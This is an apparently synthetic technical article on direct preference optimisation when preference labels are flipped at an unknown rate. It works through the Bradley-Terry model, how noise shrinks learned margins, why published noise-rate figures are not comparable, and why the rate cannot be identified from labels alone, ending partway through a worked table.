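# Robust preference optimisation from noisy labels when the noise rate is unknown

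## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and flipped labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which most developers used before. The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model standing in for one, marks the better answer. This mark is the label, and it makes one answer the winner and the other the loser. Training makes winners more probable relative to losers.

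Some labels are wrong. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, name human error and uncertain preferences as common causes, and observe that most work on preference optimisation assumes the feedback has neither problem. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO also treats every reported comparison as correct. How much harm this does depends on the DPO loss, which is based on a model of how people choose.

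### From rewards to the margin

That model is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from the results of their matches. It gives every answer a number, the reward, and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference in reward:

p = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The clean preference probability p is the chance that an error-free annotator prefers the first answer of the pair. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal rewards, 0.73 when the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 0.9 when it is higher by 2.2. This probability can be well below 1 even when nobody makes a mistake, because careful annotators disagree. At p = 0.9, one careful annotator in ten prefers the second answer.

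Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the labels. They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A setting called beta controls the size of the penalty, and a larger beta keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

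This trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, and DPO starts from it. The best possible model gives an answer y the probability

(reference probability of y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

where Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

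r(y) = beta × log(trained probability of y / reference probability of y) + beta × log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. The remaining difference is the margin, m, which is beta times the amount by which the marked winner's log-probability ratio (trained model to reference model) exceeds the marked loser's. The trained model's implied probability that the marked winner is better is sigmoid(m), so a separate reward model is unnecessary.

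The smaller beta is, the further the model must move from the reference model to reach a given value of sigmoid(m). For sigmoid(m) to reach 0.9, m must be log 9, about 2.2, so the odds of the winner against the loser must grow by a factor of 9 to the power 1/beta compared with the reference model. That factor is 81 when beta is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when beta is 0.1. The larger factor is achievable because an answer contains many tokens, and a change of about 12 per cent per token over 200 tokens is enough. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, tried both values and found 0.1 better for dialogue and 0.5 better for summarising forum posts.

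### The loss and its gradient weight

For each preference pair the DPO loss is

−log sigmoid(m)

and training lowers its average over the dataset. When the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each gradient step then raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a strength proportional to sigmoid(−m). This factor is the gradient weight.

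When a pair has m = 2, the model agrees with the label, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient weight is 0.12. When a pair has m = −2, the model ranks the answers against the label, the loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as large. If the labels are right, this weighting is useful because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Removing the weight is not a remedy for noise, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it.

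If the label on the second pair is wrong, the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 2, and m is −2 only because the record swaps the winner and the loser. The weight of 0.88 then pushes the model towards the worse answer, whereas a correct label would have pushed it towards the better one with a weight of 0.12. One wrong label therefore offsets about seven correct ones at this margin. The imbalance grows as the model improves, reaching about 55 to 1 at a margin of 4. Liang and colleagues call this weighting aggressive and warn that it may amplify the effect of wrong labels.

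### Flips and the observed preference probability

A flipped label is the reverse of the one an error-free annotator would have given. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard model of such errors, in which the true winner and loser are swapped before training with some probability epsilon, below one half, called the noise rate. The noise is uniform when epsilon is the same for every pair. Assuming uniform noise is a strong simplification, and pair-dependent noise, where the chance of a flip varies with the prompt, the answers or the annotator, needs different tools.

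The assumption of uniform noise is older than DPO. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training from people's choices between short video clips of behaviour, and extends the Bradley-Terry model with a 10% chance that the person responds at random. A random response reverses the label half the time, so this amounts to uniform noise with epsilon = 0.05.

Liang and colleagues argue that preference labels need only one noise rate. "First" and "second" are only positions, and swapping the two answers turns one kind of error into the other. Ordinary classification needs two rates because annotators may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats.

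The noise rate connects p to what the dataset can show. Let q be the observed preference probability, the chance that the recorded label prefers the first answer. There are two routes to such a label. Either an error-free annotator would prefer the first answer and no flip occurs, which has probability (1 − epsilon)p, or an error-free annotator would prefer the second answer and a flip occurs, which has probability epsilon(1 − p). Adding them gives

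q = (1 − epsilon)p + epsilon(1 − p) = epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon)p

With p = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.2, q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If 100 annotators label that pair, on average 90 prefer the first answer, of whom 72 are recorded correctly and 18 are flipped. The other 10 prefer the second answer, of whom 8 are recorded correctly and 2 are flipped. The recorded labels therefore split 74 to 26. Of the 26 labels for the second answer, 18 are errors and 8 are real preferences, and the two kinds cannot be told apart from the labels alone.

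Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect plainer:

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2 epsilon)(p − 0.5)

Uniform noise multiplies every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, here 0.6. When epsilon is below one half, the factor is positive, so the majority preference stays the same. Above one half, the majority preference reverses, and at exactly one half, q is 0.5 for every pair and the labels carry no information.

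### What plain DPO learns from noisy labels

Plain DPO, given enough data and a flexible enough model, learns q instead of p. To see this, fix a pair and write s for the model's implied chance that the first answer is preferable. Over many recorded labels, the average DPO loss on the pair is

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

The loss reaches its minimum at s = q, where its slope is zero. The gradient weights give the same result. A share q of the labels pulls the margin up with weight 1 − s, and the rest pull it down with weight s. These balance when q(1 − s) = (1 − q)s, which simplifies to s = q.

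Liang and colleagues prove this for DPO under uniform noise. The best-fitting model's preference probability is p + (1 − 2p)epsilon, which is q rearranged. It differs from the clean value by 2 epsilon × |p − 0.5|, or 0.16 in the example. A more general lemma in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same answer without assuming a noise model. The log-odds of the label, written here as log(q / (1 − q)), has the lowest DPO loss among all functions of a prompt and two answers. Its sign always agrees with the majority of recorded labels.

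The table works this out for epsilon = 0.2. The margins are those for the first answer as winner.

| Clean preference p | Observed preference q | Margin from clean labels | Margin from noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Flipped labels preserve the order of the margins but shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. Weak preferences keep about 60% of their margin, the strongest keep less than a third, and no margin can exceed log 4 (about 1.39), however strong the clean preference. The loss in the language model is larger than the probabilities suggest. With beta at 0.5 and p = 0.9, clean labels multiply the odds of the better answer against the worse one by 81, while noisy labels multiply them by about 8.

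Lowering beta lets the model move further, but no single beta can undo the effect of flipped labels, because flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. A smaller beta would correct for another kind of noise that Im and Li also study, in which annotators are unsure rather than mistaken. They model this noise by dividing every difference in reward by a constant, which shrinks all margins in proportion.

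"Order" here is relative to the reference model. A positive margin means that training has raised the odds of the better answer over the worse one compared with that model, but the better answer may still be the less probable of the two. Wills and colleagues note that both answers can lose probability while their ratio shifts in favour of the better one.

The two conditions, enough data and a flexible enough model, matter a great deal. There must be enough data to estimate q, either from repeated labels on a pair or by generalising from similar pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair with a true preference of 0.8 and only a few labels. The labels can easily all agree (three labels all favour the better answer about half the time), which makes the preference look like 1. The DPO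 loss on that pair then keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity, whatever the value of beta. If the pair has only one label and it is flipped, the margin grows without limit in the wrong direction. A model that memorises its training set can therefore learn individual flips, which is a worse outcome than shrinkage. Stopping training early limits this.

The condition on the model can fail even when every label is correct. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Its toy model has one parameter, which raises the first answer's score by exactly as much as it lowers the second's. Most of the data compare the first answer with the third, so DPO raises the first answer's score, which lowers the score of the second, the best answer. Even with unlimited clean data, the model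 ends up worse than it began. A reversed preference in a trained model therefore does not prove that labels were flipped.

A subtler limit applies when three or more answers share a prompt. DPO gives each answer its own score, so for answers A, B and C, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Clean Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this, but after flips they generally do not. Suppose p = 0.9 for A against B and for B against C, which implies p = 0.988 for A against C. With epsilon at 0.2, the observed log-odds are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two sum to about 2.1 rather than 1.34, so no set of scores fits all three. If the dataset has equally many labels on each pair, the best fit gives a probability of 0.69 for each neighbouring pair, where q is 0.74, and 0.84 for A against C, where q is 0.79. The order is still right in this example, but DPO learns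 q exactly only when the observed log-odds can be written as differences of scores, which is always possible with two answers per prompt.

The best-known corrections, including the one by Chowdhury and colleagues, in effect invert the formula for q to recover the clean preference, p = (q − epsilon) / (1 − 2 epsilon). This requires epsilon, which nobody knows for real preference data.

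## What a noise rate measures and how large it is

Some methods take the noise rate as an input, but published figures for preference data range from about 1% to 60%. Much of this spread arises because researchers use "noise rate" for three different quantities.

### Three quantities with one name

The noise rate epsilon in the formula for q measures only label flips, which occur in addition to the random choice that the Bradley-Terry model describes.

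Other researchers count the share of labels that go against the better answer, meaning the one with the higher reward. Error-free annotators choose the worse answer of a pair with probability min(p, 1 − p), so this share is positive even when epsilon is zero. If d is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over the dataset, uniform flips raise the share from d to

epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon)d

In the earlier example of 100 annotators, with p = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.2, 20 labels are flipped but 26 favour the worse answer.

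A simulation by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, shows how large d can be. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the annotator. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers drew 600 answers from one small language model and grouped them into 300 pairs. They labelled all 300,000 pairs twice, once by always choosing the answer with the higher reward and once by drawing the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs, although nobody had flipped any labels. The rewards in a typical pair must have been close, since a constant gap of 0.68 would produce the same figure. The figure also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every pair had a gap of 0.68, doubling all the rewards would cut the figure to about 20%.

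The Bradley-Terry loss already allows for this randomness, so these labels need no correction. Using 0.336 as epsilon and inverting the formula for q would give a pair with q = 0.7 a clean preference probability of (0.7 − 0.336) / (1 − 0.672), or 1.11, which is impossible.

The settings that Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used for their simulated annotators in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* imply similar figures. They measured noise as the share of labels that contradict a "gold" reward model, and adjusted each annotator until it reached a target share. One annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in reward divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 1, which gives the ordinary model, their settings imply that between 20% and 25% of labels are noisy for summaries of forum posts and just under 30% for helpful dialogue,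 again without any of the labels being flips.

The third quantity is disagreement with a reference judge. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which corrects labels during training, compared the labels of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the verdicts of an independent reward model and found that they disagreed on 22.9% of the pairs. UltraFeedback's labels come from scores that GPT-4 gave to the answers, so both judges are AI models and either could be wrong. If the reward model is always right, 22.9% of the labels are wrong, and if the labels are always right, none are. If every pair has one right answer and both judges err independently at the same rate, each is wrong about 13% of the time. The judges may also share a bias, for instance towards longer answers, and the comparison would miss the mistakes they both make because of it.

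*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives another figure for UltraFeedback. It used Cleanlab, a software library that looks for probable labelling errors, which flagged only 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.58% of HelpSteer, but 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. The three datasets with low figures score each answer separately, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won. Pan and colleagues model labels on single answers instead of pairs, which probably explains much of the gap, because a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled when it is considered alone.

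A reference can also be a score built into the task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of human labels contradicted the task's reward in two datasets where people compared clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and calls the annotations exceptionally noisy. Under uniform noise, a rate above one half would mean that labels usually favour the worse clip. Annotators who judged something other than what the reward measures would produce the same figures. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) observed much lower mistake rates, of 5% to 10%, when people compared clips of video games. These rates are close to the 5% assumed in the 2017 work on learning from video clips.

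### Where the 20% to 40% figure comes from

Gao and colleagues state in their abstract that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used to align language models are noisy, a figure that is often repeated. Their evidence is a list of rates from earlier papers, with noise defined as disagreement with a ground truth such as the preferences of experts. Most of the rates equal 100% minus an agreement or accuracy figure in the cited paper.

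Three of those papers account for most of the list. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked whether language models can replace people as judges of chatbots. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether AI labels can replace human ones in training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the reward models used to train a family of Meta chatbots.

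| Entry in the list | Noise listed | What the source compared | Agreement in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, MT-Bench | 19–37% | Human experts with each other (Zheng and colleagues) | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
| AI judge, MT-Bench | 15–34% | GPT-4 with human experts (Zheng and colleagues) | 85% without ties, 66% with ties |
| AI judge, Reddit summaries | 22% | PaLM 2 with human labels (Lee and colleagues) | 78.0% |
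| AI judge, Anthropic dialogues | 27.9–30.9% | PaLM 2 with human labels (Lee and colleagues) | 72.1% harmless, 69.1% helpful |
| AI judge, Meta dialogues | 41.4–41.9% | GPT-4 with human labels (*Llama 2*) | 58.6% helpful, 58.1% safe |
| Reward models, Meta dialogues | 35.5–36.8% | Meta's reward models with human labels (*Llama 2*) | 64.5% safe, 63.2% helpful |

Another entry gives 22% to 36% for AI judges on Chatbot Arena, but only the upper figure matches its source. GPT-4 agreed with 64% of users' votes when ties were counted, which gives the 36%. It agreed with 85% to 87% when ties were excluded, which would make the lower figure 13% to 15%. The remaining entries are for reward models and range from 21.3% to 34.8%.

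Only the row for humans on MT-Bench is direct evidence of how reliable people are. Gao and colleagues attribute it to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues chose 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, whom they considered more skilled than crowd workers. The upper figure of 37% includes cases in which one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. With three possible verdicts, two people guessing at random would agree only a third of the time. DPO labels have no ties, so the lower figure of 19% is the relevant one, though it measures how often two people disagree rather than how often one person is wrong.

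The other rows of the table test an AI judge or reward model against human labels, which are taken as the standard. GPT-4's 41.4% on Meta's data is therefore not the share of Meta's labels that were wrong. The result also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues tried three sizes of PaLM 2 on summaries. The smallest contradicted 37.3% of the human labels, and the other two contradicted 26.2% and 22%.

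The noise rate also depends on the pairs. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident, which presumably raised the agreement. Meta's annotators recorded how much better the winner was, and *Llama 2* gives the accuracy of its reward models for each grade. On safety data, the safety model's ranking contradicted 5.7% of the labels where the annotator had found one answer significantly better, and 44.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Uniform flips alone would produce the same rate in both groups. Bradley-Terry choice produces a difference of this kind because annotators split almost evenly between answers of nearly equal reward. Mistakes that people make more often on hard pairs also produce such a difference.

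The range of 20% to 40% fairly summarises how often various judges disagreed with human labels, or people with each other, but none of the traced sources estimated epsilon. The same caution applies to figures for single datasets. Im and Li repeat a claim from two earlier papers that HH-RLHF contains more than 25% noise. Cleanlab's figure for that dataset is 39%, and PaLM 2 disagreed with its human labels 28% to 31% of the time.

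### Reading a rate from annotator agreement

Agreement between annotators can give a noise rate, but only with an assumption about why people disagree. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that two annotators err independently, each with probability epsilon. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = (1 − epsilon)² + epsilon²

Solving for the error rate below one half gives

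epsilon = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and epsilon is 0.2. Each annotator errs on only 20% of pairs, but they disagree on 32% because they differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong. By the same formula, the 81% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, not 19%.

Other human agreement figures are somewhat lower. Lee and colleagues cite 73% to 77% agreement on summaries, which implies error rates of 13% to 16% under the formula. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) collects similar figures from earlier work, 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

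A newer dataset, MultiPref, has several annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs and draws mainly on requests from real users. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of these pairs as ones where annotators' preferences diverge. Cho and colleagues use other criteria to sort the pairs into 4,413 with unanimous annotators (42%), 4,774 with divergent annotators (46%) and 1,274 where most annotators called a tie (12%). These shares describe whole groups of annotators, where one dissenter can be enough to break unanimity, so they cannot be used in the formula for two annotators.

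The assumption of one right answer carries the whole calculation. If people's tastes differ, two annotators who never make a mistake agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68% again, with epsilon at zero. When tastes differ and flips occur as well, q takes the place of p, and the agreement on a pair becomes

a = 0.5 + 2(1 − 2 epsilon)²(p − 0.5)²

A higher noise rate can therefore offset a stronger preference. Each row of this table gives an agreement rate of 68%.

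| Noise rate epsilon | Clean preference p on every pair | Observed preference q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Since q is the same in all three rows, we could not tell them apart by collecting more labels of the same kind. The next section covers this problem in general.

The range widens further if errors are spread unevenly across pairs. Suppose annotators are always right on 36% of pairs and guess on the other 64%. Two annotators will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 68% of all pairs, but now 32% of their labels are wrong. The raw disagreement rate equals the error rate only in a case like this. If people instead hold firm but evenly divided opinions on those 64% of pairs, the labels look the same but none is wrong.

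An agreement rate of 68% is therefore compatible with any error rate from 0 to 32%, provided that annotators err independently and do no worse than guessing on any pair. If they share a bias, the error rate can exceed 32%, because they then agree on their mistakes.

### Whether disagreement should count as noise

Many papers on robust training count disagreement as noise. Liang and colleagues trace noisy labels to cognitive bias among annotators, and Pan and colleagues list subjective bias next to fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise. The practical reason to do so is that DPO trains a single model. If the goal is to produce the answer that most people would prefer, a label from the minority pushes the model the wrong way whether the annotator was careless or sincerely disagreed. On questions with one right answer, such as sums, a dissenting label is a mistake.

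When an annotator's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the annotator GPT-4's judgement, and in 34% of cases the annotator was willing to change the choice. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement was error rather than a difference of opinion, though some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

The same exercise supports the opposite view. Annotators called GPT-4's judgement reasonable in 75% of cases, so they often accepted that the other choice was defensible and still kept their own. Many requests can be read in more than one way. Someone who asks for advice on a job interview may want three lines or a full page, and two careful annotators can prefer different answers. *Diverging Preferences* develops a taxonomy of the causes of such disagreements.

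Labels that disagree with human ones can still lead to better results. On harmlessness, the AI labels used by Lee and colleagues contradicted about 28% of the human labels. Yet human evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, against 76% when it was trained on human labels. Counting every contradiction as an AI error would have made the AI labels look worse than the human ones, even though they were more useful.

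For setting epsilon, the case against counting disagreement as noise is stronger. The Bradley-Terry model uses the split between annotators to measure how strong a preference is, so an 80–20 split indicates a stronger preference than a 55–45 one. If the split reflects real tastes, plain DPO already aims at the right target, and the majority's answer still receives the positive margin. A practitioner who reads 68% agreement as a noise rate of 0.2 and corrects for it would turn an 80–20 split into unanimity, since (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1. The target margin for that pair would rise from 1.39 to infinity, and the model would learn to ignore the correctly recorded preferences of a fifth of the annotators.

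## Whether the labels alone reveal the rate

Preference labels put an upper limit on the noise rate, but no number of labels can determine it without a further assumption. The formula for q contains two unknowns, epsilon and p, and different pairs of values can give the same q.

### Why many rates fit the same labels

One of the argument's three premises is that labels reveal at most q. As more annotators label a pair, the share who prefer the first answer settles at q, and the labels hold no other information about that pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) reach this conclusion without a noise model. They find that, whatever process produced the labels, the data for each compared pair encode the probability that one answer beats the other.

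Another premise is that the clean preference p of each pair can take any value. The Bradley-Terry model does not restrict p when every prompt has only one pair, because every p between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference in reward. The last premise is that the noise is uniform, with epsilon below one half.

Now take any assumed rate epsilon' and invert the formula:

p' = (q − epsilon') / (1 − 2 epsilon')

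The value p' is a valid probability as long as epsilon' is no larger than either q or 1 − q. If that holds for every pair, epsilon' and the values of p' reproduce every q exactly. A dataset with n pairs gives n equations for n + 1 unknowns.

Suppose pairs from three different prompts have q = 0.74, 0.62 and 0.56. The last column gives the first pair's target margin when the correction uses the assumed rate.

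| Assumed rate epsilon' | p' where q = 0.74 | p' where q = 0.62 | p' where q = 0.56 | Target margin, first pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.575 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.625 | infinite |

Every row predicts the same labels with the same probabilities, so more labels cannot distinguish between them. An assumed rate of 0.27 is impossible because it would make the first preference probability 1.02. In statistical terms, epsilon is not identifiable. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls the same difficulty "partial identifiability" in classification with many classes.

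In every row, the three preferences lie at distances from 0.5 in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The labels therefore determine the order of the preferences and their relative strengths, but not their common scale.

The labels alone cannot establish even that epsilon is below one half. A noise rate of 0.8 also fits the labels for the three pairs if the clean preferences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, which reverses the majority preference in every pair. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) rule out such reversals by assuming that most labels are correct.

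Labelling each pair several times only measures q more precisely. Repeated labels would help identify the noise rate if every pair had one right answer. For that kind of setting, *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the item's error rates. A less flexible model may also fit best at one rate, but that result depends on an assumption built into the model's form. The same question arises for methods that estimate the rate during training, such as expectation-maximisation, which a later section covers.

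### One-sided errors

Errors can also be one-sided, for instance when annotators favour whichever answer they see first. The noise then has two unknown rates, a for pairs where an error-free label would favour the first answer and b for pairs where it would favour the second. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a lemma that replaces these two rates with one. The lemma formalises the remark by Liang and colleagues that "first" and "second" are only positions.

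The proof uses a property of the margin. If the two answers trade places and the label reverses as well, the marked winner is still the same answer, so the loss does not change. One can therefore toss a coin for each pair and make this double swap on heads. Let s be the original share of pairs whose error-free label favours the first answer. After the shuffle that share is one half, and both kinds of pair have the error rate

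s × a + (1 − s) × b

Nishimori and colleagues use an example with s = 0.8, a = 0 and b = 0.5. Of 100 pairs, the 80 that favour the first answer all have correct labels, and 10 of the other 20 have wrong ones. The shuffle leaves about 50 pairs of each kind, with about 5 errors in each, so the rate is 0.1 for both.

This equalises the rate only on average, whereas the formula for q needs the same rate on every pair. If only 10% of error-free annotators prefer the first answer of a pair in the example, the observed preference for that answer is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the recorded majority favours the wrong answer. Uniform noise at a rate of 0.1 would have given 0.18. Shuffling the dataset afterwards cannot restore the correct majority.

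The noise is uniform if the answers are put in random order before annotators see them and the annotators' bias depends only on position. Every pair then has the rate (a + b) / 2, which is 0.25 here. If the bias depends on the source of an answer, the noise remains pair-dependent even with random order. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who systematically prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. The remedies below all assume a uniform rate.

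### A pair on which everyone would agree

Suppose the dataset contains a pair on which all error-free annotators would choose the same answer. If that answer comes first, p = 1 and q = 1 − epsilon. No pair can have a larger q, so

epsilon = 1 − max q

where the maximum runs over all pairs, each in the order that makes q at least one half. Researchers who study classification call such an item an anchor point.

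In *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, Liu and Tao (2014) prove that the noise rate is never larger than the smallest probability of a noisy label, and that the two are equal if an anchor point exists. They estimate the rate by fitting a model to the noisy labels and taking its smallest predicted probability on the training data. They consider the existence of an anchor point a mild assumption, because an item far from the boundary between two classes is unlikely to belong to the wrong one.

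Blanchard and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption. Their condition, mutual irreducibility, is that neither class's distribution can contain the other as a component, and it can hold when p comes arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. They also map every combination of error rates that fits a given dataset and show that, under their condition, the correct one has the largest total, which they call maximal denoising. For uniform noise with answers in random order, this is the last row of the table, where epsilon' = 0.26.

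A second theorem supports the choice. It shows that only the rule that picks the largest total has all four properties that a rule for removing noise ought to have: it works on any two distinct noisy distributions, treats both classes alike, avoids sudden jumps in the estimated rates, and recovers the same clean distributions after slight contamination. This is a good reason to adopt the rule as a convention, but it is not evidence that a particular dataset contains a unanimous pair.

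For preferences, the assumption is harder to defend than for classes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite difference in reward makes p equal to 1. If the strongest clean preference is p_max, the estimate comes out as

1 − max q = epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon)(1 − p_max)

which is always too high when p_max is below 1. If the 0.74 pair really has p = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.2, the estimate is 0.26, and correcting with it turns a 90–10 preference into unanimity. If nobody makes mistakes and the strongest preference is 0.9, the estimate is still 0.10. Keeping the excess below 0.01 at a true rate of 0.2 takes a pair with a reward gap of about 4.1.

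A practitioner could try to estimate the rate by adding obvious pairs, such as a sensible answer against gibberish, but annotators probably make fewer mistakes on those than on the rest. In *Llama 2*, for example, the reward model contradicted 5.7% of the safety labels on the clearest pairs. If the noise were uniform, epsilon could be at most about 6% across all the safety data, including the hardest pairs, because a predictor cannot, on average, contradict new labels less often than they are flipped. It is more plausible that annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs, in which case the data have no single noise rate.

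Estimation is also a problem because the formula depends on the most extreme value of q, so one bad estimate can spoil the result. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, note that estimates at a single point improve slowly with more data in the worst case. With ten input features and a standard degree of smoothness, the error is inversely proportional to the twelfth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data.

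Their remedy is to use a group of items instead of one point. The method uses half of the data to train a score for how likely an item is to carry a given label. On the other half, it selects the highest-scoring items, subject to a minimum group size, and counts how many carry a different label. This suits preference data because each pair in the group needs only one label. If 240 of the 1,000 most clear-cut pairs carry the unexpected label, the estimate is 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.014.

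Using the group still requires an anchor. If 5% of its labels would go the unexpected way even without errors, the true rate is 0.21 instead of 0.24. The error bound that de Juan and colleagues prove includes this bias, multiplied by a factor that equals 2 / (1 − 2 epsilon) for uniform noise on two classes, which is 3.3 at a rate of 0.2 and 10 at a rate of 0.4. Without an anchor point, collecting more data cannot remove all of the bias.

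### A trusted subset

A small set of error-free labels can supply the missing equation. The simplest check is to ask the original annotators which records reverse what they meant. For slips such as wrong clicks, the share of reversals estimates epsilon directly. An annotator who misjudged the answers would not notice the mistake, so practitioners may prefer to have experts relabel some pairs. The raw rate of disagreement between the experts and the recorded labels then overestimates epsilon. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.74, the two disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.74, or 31%, although epsilon is 20%.

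Comparing both sets of labels with a third judge removes the honest disagreement. Take a reward model trained on other data, and let A be the share of expert labels that agree with its choices and B the share of recorded labels that do. The formula for q is linear in p, so it also holds for averages over pairs:

B − 0.5 = (1 − 2 epsilon)(A − 0.5)

and therefore

epsilon = (A − B) / (2A − 1)

If the reward model agrees with 80% of the expert labels and 68% of the recorded ones, epsilon = (0.80 - 0.68) / (2 × 0.80 - 1) = 0.2. The reward model does not have to be right, and one expert label per pair is enough.

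The subset can be fairly small. With 500 expert labels and 20,000 recorded labels from the same source, the standard error in this example is about 0.019, which puts epsilon between roughly 0.16 and 0.24. But the reward model must agree with the experts much more often than chance. If A is only 0.55, the standard error rises to about 0.13 and the estimate is nearly useless.

The method also depends on the experts. If they mislabel 5% of pairs, the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.17, because the method measures noise relative to the experts' own. If their tastes differ from those of the original annotators, part of that difference counts as noise. The pairs they label must be a random sample, since easy pairs would give only the rate for easy pairs.

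### Three answers to one prompt

The Bradley-Terry model can supply the missing equation, but only if the data compare at least three answers to the same prompt. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the relevant count in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. There are n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities among n answers, but only n − 1 free rewards, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

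Two answers give one probability and one free reward, so any q fits and nothing is left to check. Three answers give three probabilities and two free rewards. The spare equation can determine epsilon, but then none is left to test whether the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Four answers give three spare equations, one for epsilon and two for testing the model.

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so the gaps are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Clean log-odds equal the gaps, and 1 + 1 = 2. With epsilon at 0.2, the observed preferences are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.73, and their log-odds are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. The first two now add up to 1.14, which is 0.15 more than the third. One can search for the rate that restores the sum:

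| Assumed rate epsilon' | A over B plus B over C | A over C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.10 | −0.60 |

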